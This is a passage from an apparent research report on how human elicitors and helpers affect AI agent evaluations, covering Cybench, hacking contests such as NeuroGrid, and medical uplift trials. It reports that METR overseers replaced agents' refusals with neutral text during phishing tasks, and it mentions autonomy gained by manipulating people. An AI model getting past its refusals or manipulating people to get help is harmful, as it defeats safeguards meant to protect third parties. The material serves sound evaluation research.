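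Project Naptime and the InterCode-CTF study avoid this problem because each includes results for the same model under two teams' designs. Differences between those results therefore come from the elicitor, the scaffold and chance. In a separate test, CAI's developers ran seven models on 23 challenges with one simple scaffold, and the number solved ranged from 8 to 19. The elicitor was the same throughout, but the resulting ranking applies only to the models as that team used them. In Palisade's contests, differences between teams could come from the model or the elicitor, and the two can't be separated because Petrov and Volkov don't list the model behind each agent. Even Palisade's own two entries may have used different models, since Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models and React&Plan had used OpenAI's in the InterCode-CTF study.

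*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports experiments that varied how agents were configured, including the model, the budget and the information supplied about the task. About 54% of the variation in scores came from chance differences between runs of the same configuration. Among the things a user could control, information about the task had the largest effect. Someone who knows the subject is best placed to supply that information, so an apparent difference between two models may partly reflect what their evaluators knew.

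### A crossed design

Several teams would each have to test several models on the same tasks to separate the model's effect on scores from the team's. The table shows invented scores for three teams and three models on 100 tasks.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 66 | 58 | 50 | 58 |
| Team B | 60 | 46 | 38 | 48 |
| Team C | 54 | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| Model's average | 60 | 48 | 36 | 48 |

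Because the same three teams tested every model, the column averages give a fair comparison of the models, and X leads Z by 24 points. The row averages give a fair comparison of the teams, and A leads C by 20. If Team A had tested only Z and Team C only X, Z would have scored 50 and X 54, and readers would have thought the models nearly equal. If Team A had tested only X and Team C only Z, X would have scored 66 and Z 20, almost double the difference between their averages.

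The simple sum also assumes that a good team adds the same number of points to every model. In the table, the best and worst teams are 12 points apart on X but 30 apart on Z, so elicitation matters more for the weaker model. Project Naptime's buffer-overflow results showed the opposite, with GPT-4 Turbo gaining far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A crossed design can detect either pattern if the teams repeat their runs. With one run per task, the 18-point difference between the gaps on X and Z has a standard error of about 9 points, so there is a fair chance that it is luck.

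Teams usually bring their own scaffolds, so the table still combines the effect of the people with the effect of their software. This matters because a published scaffold is easier to pass on than the judgement needed to diagnose a new failure. To separate the two effects, each team could run its own scaffold and then a common one. Any difference that remained with the common scaffold would come from prompts, settings and diagnosis.

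Learning which human quality matters would take more than one team of each kind, because otherwise a specialist's effect can't be separated from everything else about that team. Organisers could recruit some teams with a subject specialist and some without, then randomly assign each team's hours. Palisade's entrants chose their own hours, and someone who enters after 17 hours' work may differ in other ways from a company that works for 500. None of the nine start-ups that Palisade invited to the first contest took part, and CAI's developers came forward on their own.

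Such a study would take 9 to 18 team-weeks for the nine combinations in the table if each team needed the one to two weeks that METR's current process takes for a model. Varying the hours or the expertise would add to that. No study published in 2026 appears to have given several human teams the same set of models, though one may exist. The nearest equivalent, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), crosses models with scaffolds and measures whether the models rank in the same order under different scaffolds. It reports that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when the total score doesn't improve, and that adding tasks does not always make an evaluation more reliable.

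### Why published results can't fill the gap

A cheaper alternative would be to compare results that different teams have already published for the same model. That would work only if the papers said how each team elicited its score, and the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor shows that they rarely do. The pair found 18,574 evaluations published between January 2022 and April 2026, of which 4,766 had full text that their software could read. They used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample of its work against that of human coders.

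About 72% of the full-text papers described their prompting strategy. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. That share was 3% for papers published in 2026 and zero among 705 papers on education. Only 18% of papers gave the date of the evaluation, which readers need because developers update models without renaming them.

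The audit looked for eight settings, including the prompting strategy, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold, but none of them concerns the evaluators. A paper could disclose all eight and still leave out whether the team included a subject specialist, how long it spent on prompts or whether anyone read the failed runs.

Many papers also tested models that were no longer among the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For this estimate, they assumed that evaluations without a stated date took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap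 was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nonetheless stated their conclusions in terms of "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that better elicitation or newer models would have changed any particular result. A paper may have used tools without mentioning them, so poor reporting doesn't prove that the testing itself was poor.

They also tried to trace how a high score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, could shrink to a low one. The sequence starts at 80.8% for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and falls to 9.9% after nine downgrades, such as switching off reasoning and taking away tools. Only three steps use scores measured on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. They estimated the other six from the closest published experiments. They offer the sequence only as an illustration, but consider it the most complete that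 public results allow for any benchmark.

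## What does human help during an agent run change?

Most of the work described so far happens before the scored run. Once an agent has started, a person can still restart a crashed tool, offer a hint or take over the keyboard. Any of these can turn a failure into a success, but they leave very different amounts of the work to the model. Readers can't tell which of them happened if a report mentions only "human assistance".

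### Five kinds of help

The invented dye-planning agent can illustrate the main kinds.

| Kind of help | Example | What a success then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unblocking a technical fault | The solubility database crashes and an engineer restarts it | The model can do the task when its tools work |
| Giving a hint | A chemist suggests checking how the dye reacts to heat | The model can use the suggestion, but might never have thought of it |
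| Splitting the task into steps | The chemist asks for a solvent, then a temperature, then a full plan | The model can do each step, but someone else organised the work |
| Choosing among proposals | The agent drafts eight plans and the chemist picks one | The model can produce a good plan, but may be unable to tell it from a bad one |
| Doing a step | The chemist works out the temperature and types it in | The model can do the remaining steps |

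These categories overlap. For example, an engineer who restarts the database and mentions that two dyes in it have similar names has also given the agent a hint.

Help also affects the rest of the run. If the chemist supplies the third of eight steps, the agent can attempt the fourth, which it might never have reached alone. Evaluators can use such help to test the later stages of a long task.

It also matters whether a human or the agent initiates the help. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, includes two arrangements. In one, an expert watches the agent, takes control after a critical error and then hands the task back. In the other, the agent can request a specific action and explain the need for it, and the expert carries it out. An agent that makes a sensible request has at least recognised its difficulty. METR's 2024 evaluation protocol counts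 a system as autonomous even if it relies on human help, provided it obtains that help by itself, for instance by hiring or manipulating people.

People seem to explain things to agents much more often than they take over. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with agents to recall the biggest obstacle in each task. They described both an obstacle and a response for 588 tasks. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76% of these, and the agent recovered alone in 23%. People added context or clarified the requirements in 35.2%, diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%, edited part of the work themselves in 3.2%, and took over in 0.7%.

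From these figures, *Atria Dawn* concludes that people supplied information or a new approach roughly 18 times as often as they did any of the work themselves. But while clarifying a requirement may take only knowledge of what one wants, finding the right method can be the hardest part of a job. An agent that needs a specialist's diagnosis still depends heavily on the specialist, even if it does the rest of the work itself. The figures also rely on people's memories.

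### Keeping help out of the result

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tried to supervise agents without helping them. The researchers, from the organisation now called METR, gave 12 tasks to four agents built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. A human monitored each of the 48 runs.

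Overseers usually intervened to check actions that would affect the real world, to override refusals, or to correct faults in the team's own tools. They sometimes simulated the outcome of a real-world action instead of letting it go ahead. They replaced refusals with a neutral sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and Kinniment and colleagues report that these replacements never added information about the task. In one phishing run, overseers overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions.

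Nearly all of this counts as unblocking, but simulation can be less neutral, because an overseer who plays the target of a phishing email could decide whether the attack succeeds. The team wrote instructions for such cases, and the agent in the run described above got stuck on other steps anyway.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed another 3. One agent was repeating the same actions at the end of more than half of its uncompleted tasks. A single hint might have ended the repetition in some of these runs, so the results are weak evidence of what the agents could have done with an attentive user.

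### Making help part of the test

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's success rate with and without the same help on 40 challenges from professional-level capture-the-flag contests. In unguided mode, the agent had up to 15 actions to find the secret string. In guided mode, it answered questions leading to the same goal, with up to five actions for each. The table converts the success rates into numbers of challenges.

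| Model | Solved unguided (of 40) | Solved with guidance (of 40) | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

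Guidance raised the total only from 31 to 35 successes in 320 attempts, and three models did slightly worse with it. Some of this is probably chance, because each model attempted each challenge only once. The guided agent also had only five actions left for the final question. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts in each of four scaffolds, guidance never lowered a score, and the total across the eight combinations of model and scaffold rose from 51 to 64 out of 320.

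Guidance also made harder challenges solvable. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes. With guidance and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours 3 minutes. No model solved the hardest challenge, which had taken almost 25 hours, even when given questions that pointed to the right technique.

The questions divided up the work, but they could also give away answers the model had missed. In one example, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a weakness, and the next question named the file. GPT-4o then answered the remaining questions and found the secret string. This was a complete success under the guided score, although a separate score showed that it had answered four of the five questions.

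*AutoPenBench* (2024), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), lets a person write the steps during the run. The agent reports back after each step, and the person uses the report to choose the next one. This is closer to how someone would really use an agent. But a skilled tester will write better instructions than a beginner, so the score depends on the helper as well as the model.

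### What newer models do without guidance

Newer models can do much longer cybersecurity tasks without this kind of guidance. In the AISI experiments on computing budgets, the newest models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 14 hours. That is far longer than Cybench's 11 minutes, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because Cybench's is the time of the fastest team in a contest.

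Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes FrontierCyber, a newer test from the security lab Irregular. Agents get a goal and a starting point on a real system, with no hints about where to look. In early runs, they solved some challenges outright and found previously unknown bugs in several live systems. Irregular places markers in each system to show how far an agent got, so it can credit partial progress without helping the agent. The markers can't show how an agent would handle stages it never reached, but guidance can test that.

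Agents have also improved outside hacking. METR's 2024 protocol gives making a convincing phishing site as an example of a task that takes a person one to four hours. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could succeed at 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. This suggests that such a model would do better on the tasks from 2023, but it isn't proof, because coding differs from phishing.

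### Measuring help in bits

Subtasks are either present or absent, so they give only a rough idea of how much help a model needs. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, set out to estimate how much expert information a model needs to finish a task. A simple way to put a number on such information is to count it in bits. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options takes

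bits = log2(N)

Suppose the dye agent drafts eight proposals at each of five steps, and a chemist picks the best one each time. Each choice supplies at most log2(8) = 3 bits of information, so all five supply at most 15 bits, which is enough to pick out one path from 2^15, or 32,768.

The figure is lower if the chemist's choices are predictable. If the chemist accepts the agent's top-ranked option nine times in ten, and otherwise picks each of the other seven equally often, a choice supplies about 0.75 bits on average.

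Measuring help in bits can reveal progress that doesn't show up in unassisted scores. If a model has an independent 1 in 8 chance of getting each of the five steps right, its chance of finishing alone is 1 in 32,768, and an expert who supplied every step would give it 15 bits. If a later model gets each step right half the time, its chance of finishing alone is 1 in 32, and it needs only 5 bits. But the later model would still have a 53% chance of scoring zero in 20 unassisted runs, so an evaluator who looked only at those runs could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

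The number of bits a human helper supplies does not measure how rare the necessary expertise is. "Is the database still running?" and "Will this dye survive at 45 degrees?" are both yes-or-no questions, so each answer supplies at most one bit. Anyone can check the database, but the question about the dye may need a specialist. Someone trying to misuse the agent without access to a chemist could find the answer about the dye harder to get than 15 bits of routine choices.

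The time and effort needed to check an answer also matter. If a program can recognise success immediately, as with the secret string in a hacking challenge, an attacker might try thousands of paths and not need the expert. This would be impractical if each attempt took a day in a laboratory. To learn how scarce the help is, evaluators would have to ask people with different backgrounds to provide it and record who could.

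Human help can also be measured by how much a person takes part. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested agents on crafting tasks in a game and varied the number of failures allowed before an agent asked for help. On the harder task, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human participation ratio from nearly 30% to 10%. The ratio therefore depends on the rules for asking as well as on the agent's ability. It also shares a weakness with bits, because a short contribution may require the rarest knowledge.

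### Assisted research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence from people's ordinary work. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need.

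Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also highlights this finding, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met its goal "according to its own metrics". Neither article adds an independent measurement. The tasks, models and classification all come from OpenAI, which calls its measurement efforts preliminary and excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes.

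The intervention figure is also hard to interpret because a task adds one to the total whether the researcher answered one question or rescued the agent twenty times. Some researchers may also have stepped in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded alone.

Naam uses the same data to estimate what the agents did without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview at the same success rate is three hours, which is 12 times as long. Naam warns that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks this doesn't explain the whole gap.

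Part of the gap may come from how human help is counted in the two figures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 30 with no intervention and 35 with some, and fails the other 35. Its unassisted success rate is 30% if every intervention was necessary, but 65% if none was. Naam's estimate includes only tasks completed without intervention, so it is closer to a lower bound on what the agents could have done alone. In a METR run, nobody is waiting impatiently for the result, so an agent that makes a mistake has a chance to recover.

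Naam also describes a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. The same work can look almost entirely automated or not automated at all, depending on which figure a reader uses.

A model that needs supervision can still speed up research considerably. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The report relies on unpublished Anthropic data, so outsiders can't check it.

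### Who deserves credit for an assisted success?

Assisted runs are useful because capable users correct an agent's first mistake and carry on with the task. METR says its 2024 autonomy protocol would miss the danger of a model that gives people advice or technical insights for making a weapon. A test in which no knowledgeable person works with the model could miss this danger too. Assisted runs can also provide early signs of later autonomy, as in the example where the help needed fell from 15 bits to 5.

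The main objection to assisted runs is that the model may get credit for the helper's knowledge, especially when the helper already knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues had a working solution for every Cybench challenge, so their questions could lead the agent in the right direction. Someone attacking an unfamiliar system has no such solution. But a live expert can respond to an agent's particular mistake, unlike a fixed list of questions. A guided score could therefore be higher or lower than a real user would achieve.

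Evaluators can answer much of this objection by logging every intervention and reporting assisted and unassisted scores together. The log should include what the helper saw, what they did, how long it took and whether they knew the solution. Without a log, readers can't tell how much people helped, as with the contest agent CAI, which its developers called "mostly autonomous". A report on 20 dye plans might look like this invented example, where each row also allows the help in the rows above it.

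| Help allowed | Successful plans (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Repairs to technical faults | 7 |
| Hints from an engineer who knows no chemistry | 9 |
| Hints from a chemist | 14 |
| One step done by the chemist | 16 |

The first two rows are relevant to a company that wants to leave the agent unattended, and which one applies depends on how reliable the company's tools are. The last two are relevant to someone worried about misuse by a trained chemist. The rise from 9 to 14 suggests that the chemist's knowledge helped, although a fair comparison would need several engineers and several chemists.

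A log still can't show what would have happened without the help. If the software allows it, evaluators can save the agent's state just before an intervention and let an unassisted copy continue. If the copy also succeeds, the help was unnecessary in that case. The chemist should also attempt similar plans without the model, as in an uplift trial.

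## Do human operators help or hold back the model in hacking contests?

Much of the help described so far came from researchers who knew the agents well and sometimes knew the answers. In hacking contests, players whose skills vary widely decide for themselves, under time pressure, what to ask a model and when to trust it.

### A university contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest that researchers from IBM and the university William & Mary ran on campus. Of the 95 people who took part, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. The 17 challenges were new, so a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each challenge was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, for a total of 7,700.

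Participants could use a chat assistant that offered three of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The assistant could suggest commands and look up reference material, but participants ran the commands and submitted the answers themselves. The researchers logged 2,299 messages from 38 participants. A trained coder labelled the quality of the prompts, how much work each participant handed over to the assistant, and whether each task succeeded.

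The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the same challenges, running each agent with each of the three models. Each of the twelve combinations got up to three attempts per challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt.

| Agent | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 (of 17) | Solved with Opus 4.1 (of 17) | Solved with Haiku 3.5 (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
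| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best configuration scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees according to the paper's introduction, or $95.32 according to a later section. The two strongest agents could install tools and run any command. The other two, built for hacking contests, had a more restricted set of tools. The gap between the best and worst agents was nine challenges with Sonnet 4.5 but only two with Haiku 3.5. As in Project Naptime, a good scaffold helped a strong model much more than a weak one.

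### What the players did with the model

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but during it participants most often handed over the whole task. A typical prompt contained the challenge description and an instruction such as "solve this". The coder graded 1,430 prompts, rating 329 high quality and 537 low quality. The low-quality prompts gave the model little or no information, context or guidance.

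Players tended to run whatever the assistant suggested. A median of 23 seconds passed between the assistant suggesting a command and the player reporting its output, and players rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and concluded that players were often just passing messages between the model and the computer. An autonomous agent runs commands and reads their output itself, so a player who adds nothing else mainly slows the model down.

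Players with more AI experience used recognised prompting techniques, such as working through a problem in steps, about 66% of the time, compared with 23% for less experienced users. Their success rate was 62%, compared with 27%. Novices' logs contained 91% of the model's safety refusals. In one case, the model refused when a player bluntly asked for a target's social security number. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context, rather than limits in the model's reasoning, often kept players from solving a challenge.

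Players with security knowledge helped in a different way, by telling the model what they suspected and which error messages or tool outputs mattered. One high-scoring team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. On a difficult hardware challenge, another team asked pointed questions and solved the whole first part, getting further than any autonomous agent. On an easier coding challenge, the same team gave the model only the description and did no better than the agents. This contrast suggests that the team's advantage came from the information it added, though the two challenges also differ in other ways.

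Higher-scoring teams gave the model whole challenges early on, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later divided the harder ones into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams did the reverse, starting with narrow questions and ending up asking the model what to try next. Some of the weakest teams kept giving the model the same challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer.

### Can AI experience replace security knowledge?

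AI experience seemed to make up for a lack of security expertise to some extent. Among participants with little security expertise but substantial AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Among those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Only three participants had security knowledge without much AI experience, and two of them solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers generally had both security expertise and AI experience.

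Even a complete beginner could benefit from the model. One participant who reported no security knowledge asked it to explain things, then applied the explanations in new requests. This player solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among the 12 people with no expertise. They said afterwards that their greatest difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. Participants rated their own security knowledge, and only three of the 41 counted as experts. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten has practised security as well as prompting, so this measure also partly reflects security experience.

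The reported percentages also don't quite fit the participant numbers. With ordinary rounding, 64% and 91% can both be right only for a group of at least 11 people, and 85% needs a group of at least 13. Together, the two groups would have at least 24 people with little security expertise, but the paper lists 22. It may have used different cut-offs in different places. One person did all the coding. The success rates also leave out tasks with unclear outcomes, which were about a third of those with a recorded ending.

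### A fair contest between people and agents?

The study had no group of players without AI, so it can't show whether the assistant raised or lowered their scores. The comparison with the agents is also uneven, because the agents could act directly on a computer while players had to copy commands and results to and from a chat window. Some of the agents' lead may therefore come from better software rather than better prompting. Giving some players an agent instead of a chat assistant would help separate these two causes.

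People also did a lot of work on the "autonomous" agents before the runs began. The researchers wrote six prompts for Claude Code and reported the results of the best one, which probably overstates Claude Code's performance because they chose the prompt using the same challenges. The winning agent's developers ran it themselves. They had designed it to plan ahead and use ordinary tools directly, and it needed little more than an instruction to solve the challenge. So the contest partly compared students writing prompts under pressure with professionals who had done their elicitation in advance.

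The claimed advantage in speed is uncertain too. Tang and colleagues write that the best agent reached its score after running for about four hours, but its average times for all 17 challenges add up to nearly 15 hours. The shorter figure may leave out failed attempts that came after the agent's last success.

### A few hints at the right moment

The winning agent's developers then worked with it on the five challenges it had failed, an approach Tang and colleagues call "pair hacking". Together they solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700, enough for first place among both people and agents.

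In one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its computer lacked. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the program another way, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. In the terms used for the earlier dye example, the person gave two hints and fixed one technical fault. The agent did most of the work but probably wouldn't have finished without this help.

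The result shows that a small amount of expert help can matter, but the comparison is biased in the human's favour. The developers revisited only failures, so their involvement could not lower the score. They also didn't give the agent another autonomous attempt, which might have succeeded without their help.

Tang and colleagues argue that people and agents have complementary strengths, partly because human teams did better at reverse engineering, the analysis of programs without their source code. They report a gap of about 10 percentage points, but that figure is the sum of the gaps on three challenges. On average, human teams solved 20% of these challenges and agents solved 17%. The agents' average includes weak models, and with Sonnet 4.5 the two best agents each solved two of the three.

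In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a 2025 competition in which entrants could steer a model themselves, build an autonomous agent or combine the two. Autonomous and combined entries completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use than human-steered entries did. But entrants chose their own approach, and judges could award up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or customised systems, so the more skilled or ambitious teams may have preferred those systems.

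### NeuroGrid

In a much larger contest, AI seems at first to have given most teams a large advantage, the opposite of what the university study found. In November 2025, Hack The Box, which had supplied the challenges for Palisade's contests, ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge, and compares them at several levels of the rankings.

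| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate relative to human-only | AI-assisted speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not stated |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But there were eight times as many human teams, so an exceptional one was more likely to be among them.

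Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure by dividing the AI-assisted teams' success rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaging the ratios. It does not mean that a typical AI-assisted team solved 3.2 times as many challenges, because a challenge that few teams solve can have a large effect on the average. For example, if AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and human teams solve them 50% and 1% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 5. These average 3.1, but the AI-assisted teams solve only about 27% more in total. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

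Some of the decline at the top of the rankings also occurs because solve rates can't exceed 100%. If leading human teams solve a challenge 60% of the time, the ratio of AI-assisted to human solve rates can't exceed 1.67. If the company ranked each group separately, the top 5% of AI-assisted teams would be only six teams. The decline is therefore weak evidence that AI is less useful to experts.

### Who gained from AI?

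Press accounts of NeuroGrid differ on which teams benefited from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in challenges solved. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) emphasised gains for experienced teams and reported that weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams.

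Both accounts can be right, because one is mainly about how many challenges teams solved and the other mainly about speed. In Hack The Box's figures, the relative advantage in solving was largest across the whole field, while the advantage in speed was largest among the best teams. Mitchell describes the elite teams' gain as up to 4.1 times more output, but the company calculated that number from the time taken per challenge. The corresponding advantage in solving was 1.69 times.

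Hack The Box's speed measure may also make weaker AI-assisted teams look slow, because it timed only the teams that solved a given challenge. If an agent helps a slow team solve a challenge it would otherwise have missed, its slow time counts against the AI-assisted group, while a similar human-only team that never solves the challenge is left out of the comparison.

Help Net Security wrote that, among all teams that solved challenges, AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average, whereas Hack The Box reported that they were 43% faster. Hack The Box used median times, which may explain the difference, since a few very slow teams can raise an average without changing the median much. Hack The Box also warned against dismissing AI's speed "based on aggregate totals alone", so the totals may have been less favourable to AI.

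Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells cybersecurity training. Its report, subtitled "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025", recommends training staff in both security and AI. The report also treats low-ranked teams as early-career workers and high-ranked teams as elite professionals, although a team's rank in one contest doesn't show what stage its members have reached in their careers.

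NeuroGrid had no separate group of agents working without people, so the company's data can't show what people added, though it claims that combinations of people and AI win at every level. In some teams, people may have added very little. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes the AI side of the event as "AI-only" and reports finishing fifth without solving any challenges manually. 0ca launched agents, noticed when they stopped and prompted them to try something else, though one phase of the work involved more interaction with a coding tool.

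0ca's account includes a clear case of an operator holding a model back. To save money, 0ca started with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and moved to stronger ones in stages. 0ca first tried GPT-5.1-Codex on the last day, and it solved two hard challenges and two medium ones. 0ca later regretted being too cautious and not running several agents in parallel from the start. The caution came from underestimating the models and having a limited budget. Still, no AI team solved any of the three remaining challenges, while the best human team solved all three.

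### Why agents in the leading teams don't prove much

In its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box let teams register accounts specifically for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams had such accounts, including 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th.

That is a strong association, but good teams may have been more likely to bring agents. A company with skilled security staff can probably also afford model fees and engineers to set up the software. Hack The Box itself states that the association doesn't prove that agents improved performance. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the teams that brought agents were mostly those that least needed help.

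The agents' direct contribution was fairly small. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags (the secret strings) and earned 4.6% of the points. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active. These figures could underestimate the use of AI, since a player might consult a model and submit the answer from an ordinary account. To find out whether agents caused teams to do better, organisers would have to assign the agents at random.

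### A comparison from medicine

Neither of the larger contests tested the same model both alone and with people, but a medical trial did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources, and the rest had only those resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that discusses the trial, 50 doctors took part, and the graders didn't know which group each doctor was in.

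The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial may have missed a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On the measures introduced earlier, uplift was 76/74, or about 1.03, and synergy was 76/92, or about 0.83.

The researchers suggested that doctors wrote ineffective prompts, held on to their first impressions or rejected correct advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial didn't test these explanations. The difference matters because a prompting course would help doctors who write ineffective prompts but might do nothing for those who receive the right diagnosis and ignore it.

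People can fail to benefit even when they don't have to write a prompt. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public how urgently someone with given symptoms needed care, then showed them a saved answer from ChatGPT. Their accuracy was 54.8% before reading it and 54.2% afterwards. Another group saw advice from a symptom-checking app and improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Poor prompting can't explain the lack of improvement with ChatGPT, but its advice may have been less accurate or less clear than the app's.

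### When does the operator add something?

An operator can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the model's chance of success alone, r the chance that the operator rescues a failing run, and d the chance that the operator derails a successful one. Then

assisted success = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

A human operator helps the model when they rescue more runs than they derail. Suppose an operator rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed and derails 10% of those that would have succeeded. A model that succeeds 20% of the time alone would succeed 42% of the time with this operator. A model that succeeds 90% of the time alone would drop to 84%, because it has few failing runs to rescue.

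In pair hacking, the developers worked only on challenges the agent had already failed, so they could not lose any it would have solved alone, and they rescued two out of five. A player who works with the model through a chat window takes part in every step, including those the model could have managed alone. That is worthwhile if the player knows something useful that the model doesn't, such as why a server is behaving oddly. A player who only pastes in the description and relays commands is unlikely to rescue a challenge and has many chances to leave something out.

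The best time for a human operator to step in is probably after the model stops making progress. Anthropic reports that at a contest in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Newer models would probably get further, but a specialist's time would still be better spent on the challenges that remain than on those a model can finish in an hour.

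This is easier in a hacking contest than in most work, because the secret string shows which runs have succeeded and should be left alone. The doctors had no such signal, so they had to judge whether to trust GPT-4's diagnosis or their own. Someone who can't tell which is right may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

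## What do randomised trials show about novices and trained users?

Teams in hacking contests usually choose whether to use AI, so their results can't show how much the model helped. A randomised uplift trial avoids this problem by assigning access to the model at random.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose performance to measure. They may recruit only novices, or sort participants into skill tiers and randomly assign people within each tier to work with or without a model. An overall average could hide that beginners gained a lot and trained users gained nothing. The group without a model normally keeps internet access. The researchers also set a time limit and choose the main outcome before they see any results.

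The difficulty of the task limits what a trial can find. If nearly everyone fails in the time allowed, with or without a model, the results can't show much uplift however good the model's advice was. The same is true if nearly everyone succeeds. Two important trials that began in 2025 set tasks that most participants could not finish.

### RAND's hacking trial

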